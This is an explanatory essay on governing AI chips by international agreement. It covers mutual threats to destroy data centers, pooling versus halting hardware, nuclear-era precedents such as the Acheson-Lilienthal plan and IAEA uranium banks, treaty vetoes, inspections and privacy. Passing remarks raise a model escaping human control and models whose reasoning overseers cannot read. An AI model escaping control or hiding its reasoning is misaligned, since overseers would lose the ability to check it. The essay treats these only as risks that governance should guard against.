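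If losing its data centers would be a tenth as bad for China as the disaster, a strike would be worthwhile only if China believed it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points. Presidents change, and the public might lose interest in a danger that hadn't appeared after ten years. The losses from a strike would also keep growing. Davidson points out that China would have to destroy the American chip factories and robots as well, or the United States could quickly rebuild. Plan A would put those in special zones within the rival's reach, so carrying out the threat would destroy most of both countries' physical economies. He notes that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get American export controls on its chips removed, and the pressure against this arrangement would be far greater.

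Kokotajlo agrees that the loss would be huge and says it should be. He doesn't want governments deleting each other's computing power over a tariff, so the loss has to be large enough that only something worse would justify it. Plan A gives the example of a Chinese company that finds a way for models to keep learning on the job, which alarms American regulators. The United States probably wouldn't destroy anything over that. It would argue, impose tariffs or, as he suggests, leave China out of the next Olympics.

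Kokotajlo also concedes that the bluff could fail. In his example, a new American president favors faster AI and researchers have made real progress on safety. The United States announces a push to superintelligence. The other governments are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies, so they let it go ahead and hope for the best. He still prefers this to the present situation, because progress would have been slower for several years and because governments that decline to strike must think the risk is fairly low.

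That answer is reasonable if governments judge the risk well, but Kokotajlo's greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. The answer also doesn't account for hesitation. A government willing to strike might still need a few days to decide, and by 2040 that could be too long.

Davidson's possible remedy is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would remove the hesitation but make false alarms much more serious. Kimpson and colleagues set their power meter to allow false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations, which would mean about three a day for each building. Automatic destruction would need far better evidence than any single instrument can now provide.

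### Pulling the trigger for other reasons

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argued in an online exchange with Kokotajlo that either government might use the threat for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by triggering the destruction of both sides' data centers. China might fear that an unstable American president would do the same on a whim. Before signing, each government would weigh a vague danger from AI against a specific new power for its main rival.

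The critic thinks the lack of a clear signal makes this worse. The United States and Russia have radar stations that can detect a missile launch, and each knows that the other has them. With AI, governments would rely on the opinions of experts who often disagree. A government that claimed to be stopping a dangerous project might be lying or mistaken, and others would have trouble telling which.

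Earlier in the exchange, Kokotajlo said that his team had debated how much structure to give the plan and would gladly adopt a better system for settling disputes. He thought that even a loose arrangement was a significant improvement on none. In the interview, he again argued that the cost should deter a government from using the threat for a minor advantage. But he also said that an unrelated war, perhaps over Taiwan, might break the agreement. He would want the new data centers destroyed in that case too, so that neither side could use them to race.

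Forethought's figures cast some doubt on the critic's example. After a strike in 2040, America's lead over China in computing power would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1. The United States would therefore have more to gain in chips, though China might still come out ahead if its factories and services needed less AI.

### Halting hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed, nobody would have a huge new stock of chips to race with, and building one would take time.

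The drawback is that progress from more chips is probably safer than progress from better algorithms. Developers with plenty of computing power can run large models that reason in text people can read and check. If computing power were scarce, they would be tempted to use smaller, more efficient models that reason in numbers nobody can read. New algorithms are also easier to steal than data centers. Developers could limit the damage from theft by choosing methods that work only at a large scale, or by fitting their software so closely to their own hardware that it ran badly on anyone else's.

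Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start by halting the hardware buildup because that decision is easier to reverse. Governments could build more chips later if they wanted them, whereas undoing a buildup would mean destroying valuable data centers and factories, which people would resist.

Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it, but he preferred his own version for several reasons. Governments can destroy chips, but they can't make people forget an algorithm. A safe method might also need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one, and developers could supply that only if the stock of chips was growing. He also suspects that new designs are more likely than larger versions of familiar ones to break existing safety methods.

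### What changes when the stock is fixed

An agreement that pooled surrendered chips and closed the factories would halt hardware growth, and the pooled stock would shrink as chips wore out. The 25-fold and 600-fold figures wouldn't apply to such an agreement, because they come entirely from chips that Plan A would add later.

Unused algorithms would still be a danger. If the stock wore out evenly over five years while algorithms improved threefold a year, then after four years the remaining fifth of the chips could do 16 times as much useful training as the full stock could at the start. If better algorithms had the same effect as more chips, an intelligence explosion would then run about seven times faster. Scher and colleagues' restrictions on research would matter more against this danger than any threat to destroy the chips.

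The threat would be more believable because carrying it out would cost much less. The five largest American owners had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the written-down price of $21 billion to $26 billion per million, those were worth roughly $290 billion to $360 billion, or about 1 percent of a year's American output. China's 1.8 million, including the estimated smuggled chips, were worth $38 billion to $47 billion. The full loss would be larger, since many businesses use the services these chips provide, but it would be far smaller than the loss of most of the physical economy.

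However, if every surrendered chip sat within the rival's reach and none were kept in cold storage, China would be the one tempted to strike for other reasons, because it could give up 1.8 million of its own chips to eliminate 14 million American ones. Such a strike would erase the American lead, whereas under Plan A in 2040 a strike would widen it. The United States would therefore have good reason to refuse this arrangement. Negotiators could expose equal numbers of chips on each side, but about 12 million American chips would then stay at home, where the American government could seize them.

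Destroying a fixed stock of chips would also achieve little if the factories stayed open, since they could replace all the world's AI chips in about 13 months. Davidson's point that the factories would have to be eliminated too applies as much to surrendered chips as to new ones.

The effect of the threat would change as the chips aged. If rents fell by a factor of 1.8 each year, a chip would earn about a tenth of its original rent after four years. Destroying it would then cost the striker little but would also hardly punish a cheater. The chips could still train models, so other governments would have to rely on destroying them before a banned training run finished. Their ability to do that would depend on how far the site is from the home state's troops and how quickly inspectors raise the alarm.

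## Who would own, guard and run the facility: institutional models

An inspector's alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. Before pooling chips, the signatories would have to agree on who owns them, who guards them, who approves what they compute, who can veto a decision, who receives the computing time or the income, and what happens when a member leaves. Governments have argued over most of these questions for uranium and plutonium, starting seven months after the atomic bombings of Japan.

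### International ownership: the plan of 1946

In January 1946 the American government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, to propose international controls on atomic energy. Consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the government's electricity projects in the Tennessee Valley, did most of the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of their ideas. The State Department published the result as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

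The consultants doubted that inspectors could police governments that ran dangerous plants of their own. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a body under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium supplies, the more dangerous reactors and the plants that separate bomb material. Governments and companies would keep the safer activities under license. National power plants would get only the fuel they needed, according to Milestone Documents' *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. The consultants also thought that an organization doing research and building reactors would attract better scientists than one that only policed other people.

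The consultants didn't expect the Authority to defend its own plants. A United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the army of the host country. Instead, the Authority would spread its plants and stocks among countries, so that if a government seized those on its territory, other countries would have similar plants on theirs. Everyone would recognize the seizure as a danger signal. The consultants estimated that the government would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war.

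Negotiators could spread chips in the same way. If ten countries each hosted 100,000 chips from the reference stock, a host that seized its site would get only a tenth of the total. But it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days, so other governments would have about three weeks to respond instead of a year. Having similar sites would also protect them less. A country could hope to deter a rival's bombs with its own, but if the danger is a model that escapes human control, training a second one would not protect anyone. Spreading the sites would mainly help governments that fear falling behind.

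President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before the controls were in place. The UN's atomic commission approved a version of the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

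The consultants had tried to reassure American readers that, because the existing plants were in the United States, a breakdown at any point in the transition would leave the country "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The Soviet government had good reason to object to this. China could object to an AI agreement on the same grounds, because American companies hold most of the world's AI chips and would have the advantage if the agreement collapsed halfway. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids part of the problem by giving both countries the same 120 days to consolidate their chips.

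An international owner would also have to pay for the chips. Buying the reference stock at its written-down price would cost more than 40 times the IAEA's regular yearly budget of roughly half a billion dollars. The owner could borrow against the rent, but if rents fell 1.8-fold a year, the rent left after the costs of pooling wouldn't quite cover the purchase price. Governments would avoid this expense if the present owners kept the chips.

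### Uranium banks

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much more modest plan to the United Nations. Governments with nuclear material would each give some of it to a new international agency, which would store it and allocate it to uses such as electricity and medicine. Eisenhower said that scientists could make this bank of material "essentially immune to surprise seizure". No government would have to stop making bombs or admit inspectors to a bomb factory. Two days later he wrote in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

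The IAEA opened in 1957, but the large uranium bank it was meant to run was never created. Countries with uranium to offer mostly preferred to supply their partners directly, which gave them influence over the buyers. The IAEA became known mainly for its inspections.

Under Article XII.A.5 of its statute, the IAEA can require countries in the projects it supervises to deposit with it any surplus plutonium and other bomb material that they recover from used fuel. It must return the material promptly when the owner asks for it for a permitted use. The IAEA has never used this power. From 1978 to 1982, experts from member countries tried to design a plutonium store, but they couldn't agree on what counted as surplus or how much an owner should have to prove before taking its plutonium back.

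Sealed chips would raise the same argument. If owners could withdraw them by stating a peaceful purpose, the seals would do little to restrict their use. If a rival's inspectors had to agree that the purpose was real, owners might see the store as confiscation. This would be easier to settle before anyone handed over chips. For example, the agreement could allow chips to leave only as certified scrap or after engineers had fitted them with secure controls.

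The IAEA opened a uranium bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and filled it two years later with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Donors gave the $150 million it cost, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by Warren Buffett. The IAEA owns the uranium, Kazakhstan guards it at a metal plant, and Russia and China have agreed to let shipments cross their territory. A country can buy from the bank at the market price if its normal supply has failed, it can't find another seller and it is in good standing with the inspectors. The IAEA's governing board fixed these conditions in advance, so the director general can approve a sale without a political vote.

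Russia owns and guards a similar reserve of 120 tonnes of uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia, but has promised to release it when the IAEA asks.

Both reserves work partly because little is at stake. Their uranium can't be used in weapons without more enrichment, and no country had to surrender anything to create the reserves. The Kazakh bank holds less than 1 percent as much fuel as Russia delivered under Megatons to Megawatts. The fixed conditions are probably the most useful part to copy. Governments could reserve a tenth of a pooled stock for universities and for countries without chips, and publish the conditions for using it, so that the powers hosting the chips couldn't refuse an applicant for political reasons.

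### Two governments with a veto each

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave chips with their present owners. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates inspections. The Council would appoint the agency's director-general for a four-year term, and either member could veto the agency's decisions.

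In an earlier version of the draft, a much stronger central agency did the checking itself. Scher and colleagues now centralize only what they think must be. They expect the United States and China each to insist on verification based on its own analysis, and they note that giving an international agency enough spies to satisfy both would be unprecedented. The agency would therefore have to pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered.

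Other countries would have little say. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they could not vote, and it could amend the agreement without their consent. A country that disliked an amendment could withdraw, but only by giving up its chips. Taiwan might not be able to sign at all, despite the importance of its chip factories. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, which could serve as a model.

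The vetoes cause the most trouble when one of the two leading powers is the suspect. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspicious site at short notice, but both Council members would have to approve it, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it within 12 hours. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so nobody knows whether a powerful country would let the inspectors in.

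A finding that somebody had broken the agreement would also need both votes. The IAEA's board has 35 members and can decide against the country concerned, as it did when it reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Scher and colleagues instead rely on each government to reach its own conclusions. A member with credible evidence could take protective action, including military action as a last resort, and the Council would review it afterwards, which would again need both votes.

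Their rules for leaving are stricter than any they found in earlier treaties. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Council approved or disable them. This is believable for a country with 10,000 chips, which would fill 1,250 servers, but much less so for the United States, whose largest owners hold more than a thousand times as many. Inspectors could not remove those chips against the government's wishes, and the government could veto any proposed destination.

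Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures like those in Plan A, including mutual shutdown switches and sites in third countries, but leave them out of their draft to keep its deterrence to a minimum. The rule on leaving, for the two countries that matter most, therefore depends on how each is willing to respond if the other leaves.

### Companies under a shared ceiling

In Plan A, the United States and China would set the limit on what companies' models can do through a body called the Consortium. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as observers that don't really vote. In return for following the rules, they would receive data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth from AI.

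In the scenario, ordinary citizens also receive a yearly dividend, which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These sums depend on extraordinary growth, and an agreement that only pooled existing chips could pay nothing close to them. At March 2026 prices, a full year's rent on the reference stock would come to about $60 per American if all of it went to the public.

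*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) divides the work among several institutions. National regulators would supervise the companies. An International AI Agency would check the regulators and help share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield also describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out the largest training runs.

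The threat to withhold chips is credible because few companies make them. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A country that lost access would keep the chips it already had but would fall behind quickly as everyone else bought more. Under an agreement that closed the factories, there would be no new chips to withhold, and members would need another reason to stay.

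### One laboratory for everyone

CERN, the European physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, belongs to about two dozen countries. They pay according to national income, and each has one vote on its council. Several writers have suggested a similar laboratory for AI. The strictest version, proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis in 2023, would make a multinational institution the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

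A single laboratory would be easier to monitor than two rival networks of data centers, since every member would have staff inside, but it would be harder to govern. Members would fight over where to build it, because the host could seize everything at once, and researchers might carry its discoveries home. Both risks have been smaller at CERN because it publishes its results and has no stockpile that a government would want to seize.

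Voting would also be awkward. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. With one vote per country, members that had contributed almost nothing could outvote the United States. If members had votes in proportion to their chips, the United States could decide everything alone. Requiring more than 85 percent of those votes would give the United States and China each a veto, but the other countries could not block anything even together. This arrangement is close to the Executive Council in the November draft.

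The *Blueprint* proposes that mid-sized countries build frontier models together, without either superpower. Such a group would start with a small share of the world's chips. It could rent more capacity from the pool if the pool's owners agreed, but the draft's ban on large training runs would rule out most of what the group wants to do.

A joint laboratory is also a poor way to run a pool used mainly to answer customers' questions, but it would suit the safety research that governments might allow alongside that work. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored development project could be one of the conditions for eventually lifting the restrictions they propose, so a small laboratory inside the pool might be a first step toward such a project.

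| Model | Owner | Guard | Who approves use | Who can veto | Who benefits | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority, 1946 | The Authority | Token UN guard | The Authority | Left to negotiators | Host countries get power; others bid for reactors | Other countries still have similar plants |
| Uranium bank in Kazakhstan | IAEA | Kazakhstan | Director general, under fixed conditions | Nobody, for a single sale | Countries cut off from the market | It can no longer buy |
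| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Present owners | Owners and host state | US and Chinese inspectors, for larger training runs | United States and China | Owners and customers | Chips leave the country or are disabled |
| Plan A | Companies | Operators, with rival auditors present | Regulators, under a shared ceiling | In effect, United States and China | Companies, citizens and observer countries | The rival can stop or destroy its chips |
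| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Companies | Owners and host state | National regulators, to agency standards | In effect, countries that export chips | Companies and member countries | It gets no new advanced chips |
| Joint laboratory | Member governments | Host state | The laboratory's council | Depends on the voting rule | Members | It loses access |

### Settling a dispute

The critic who debated Kokotajlo online thinks the AI Futures Project left out the most important part of a deal, which is how to resolve disputes. In the scenario, governments ban a training method when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe. The critic thinks an agreement settles little if it leaves the strongest parties to threaten each other case by case, and contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different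 results from a contest of strength.

The critic doesn't think the omission is an accident. Any tie-breaking rule that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and neither would give the deciding vote to a third country. So although Kokotajlo has offered to adopt a better procedure, it may be hard for anyone to propose one.

The trade example also shows the limits of procedure. The World Trade Organization has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. But a procedure can be useful without being permanent, and the system had settled disputes between large economies for nearly 25 years before then.

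Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation isn't satisfactory, the Council can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Even if both Council members voted at once, the complaint would take about a week to resolve. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete more than a quarter of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and clusters joined by fast links could complete all of it.

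Negotiators could agree that a complaint automatically switches off the suspected cluster until a decision is made, so that a slow decision would no longer help a cheater. Switching off 100,000 chips for a week would lose about $40 million in rent at the March 2026 price, which is small compared with the danger. If inspectors found nothing wrong, the government that complained could pay the lost rent, which would discourage complaints meant only to harm a competitor. The rule would need a yearly limit, though, because American companies own far more chips than Chinese ones and would lose much more from repeated shutdowns.

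An automatic shutdown works only if inspectors or a foreign government can carry it out. If the operator has to do it, a cheater will refuse, but the refusal would be as clear a signal as the seizure that Lilienthal's consultants imagined.

### Who could read what people ask

The same critic objects that Plan A would let governments see how almost everyone uses AI. The monitoring equipment would let them read the data passing through the chips, and by the 2030s most business, politics and research might depend on those chips. The plan would let data centers delete users' questions immediately on only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, a tenth of the reference stock. Another 100 million could have a weaker, probabilistic version of this protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. The plan would also end the training of new open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines.

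A Plan A author replied that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, because fewer companies in fewer countries would control AI, and that the plan would still work reasonably well if it dropped the ban on open-weight models and allowed much more private use. Astral Codex Ten notes that companies already watch their users. OpenAI staff debated whether to warn the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and decided not to.

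The Canadian example is less reassuring than it sounds, because a government with its own equipment on the cables might not have to ask a company for a user's conversations. Today it usually has to ask, and the company can object in court. One participant in the discussion suggested that countries would compete for customers by proving they weren't spying, and that European governments would audit one another to protect their own secrets. The critic doubted that European governments would extend that protection to foreigners.

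Inspectors would need much less access to a pool limited to existing models. A probe on the power cable can help show, without revealing anyone's question, that the chips are running inference, and the traffic recorders that Cankaya and colleagues propose would give inspectors only hashes. At about 130 random checks a day, very few user questions would reach the secure room to be re-run, and the computers there could report only whether the answer matched.

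An agreement could keep readable data in the operator's hands and bar governments from installing equipment that records it. This rule would hold only while members considered inference itself safe. If they pooled models that could help someone build a biological weapon, inspectors would want to know what people were asking, and users would lose much of their privacy. Governments that wanted to protect that privacy would have to restrict which models the pool could run.

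### Pooled power in a few hands

One participant in the online discussion argued that every plan for controlling AI has a version that is identical except that the people in charge keep the power for themselves. Plan A without its privacy rules is an example. The governments and companies carrying out the plan could agree on that version among themselves, and it would suit all of them better. Astral Codex Ten similarly concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open-weight models and skip the requirement that companies share their algorithms.

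Friedman thinks Plan A overlooks how AI could strengthen the Chinese Communist Party at home. The scenario assumes that power in China wouldn't concentrate by default, which Friedman finds believable only if power means control of the world's most advanced technology. An international agreement could make this worse if foreign inspectors certified a government's data centers as compliant while that government used them to watch its own citizens. The draft's limits apply to training, so an inspector could find nothing to report.

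Kokotajlo answered the online objection by saying that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of several governments, some of them democracies, is far better than a single dictator. Plan A forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Scher and colleagues similarly think that without an agreement, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They admit that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, and suggest shared control, narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards.

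Both answers compare an agreement with an unrestrained race, which is a low standard. Negotiators who have already decided to limit AI also have to compare pooling with destruction. Destroying chips leaves nobody in control of them, although whoever owns the remaining chips becomes more powerful. Pooling lets most owners keep ownership of their chips but creates the power to switch off a large part of the world's AI, which hardly anyone has now. In the draft and in Plan A, that power belongs mainly to the United States and China, and neither plan gives other countries much protection if the two agree to use it against them.

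Hosting is probably the best protection those countries could get. If some of the pooled chips were in Brazil, India or Norway, for example, the two powers would have to consider the host's interests before making a decision. In 1946, Lilienthal's consultants similarly proposed placing dangerous plants inside the countries that feared the United States. They also wanted to keep the stocks as small as the economics allowed, to limit what any host could seize.
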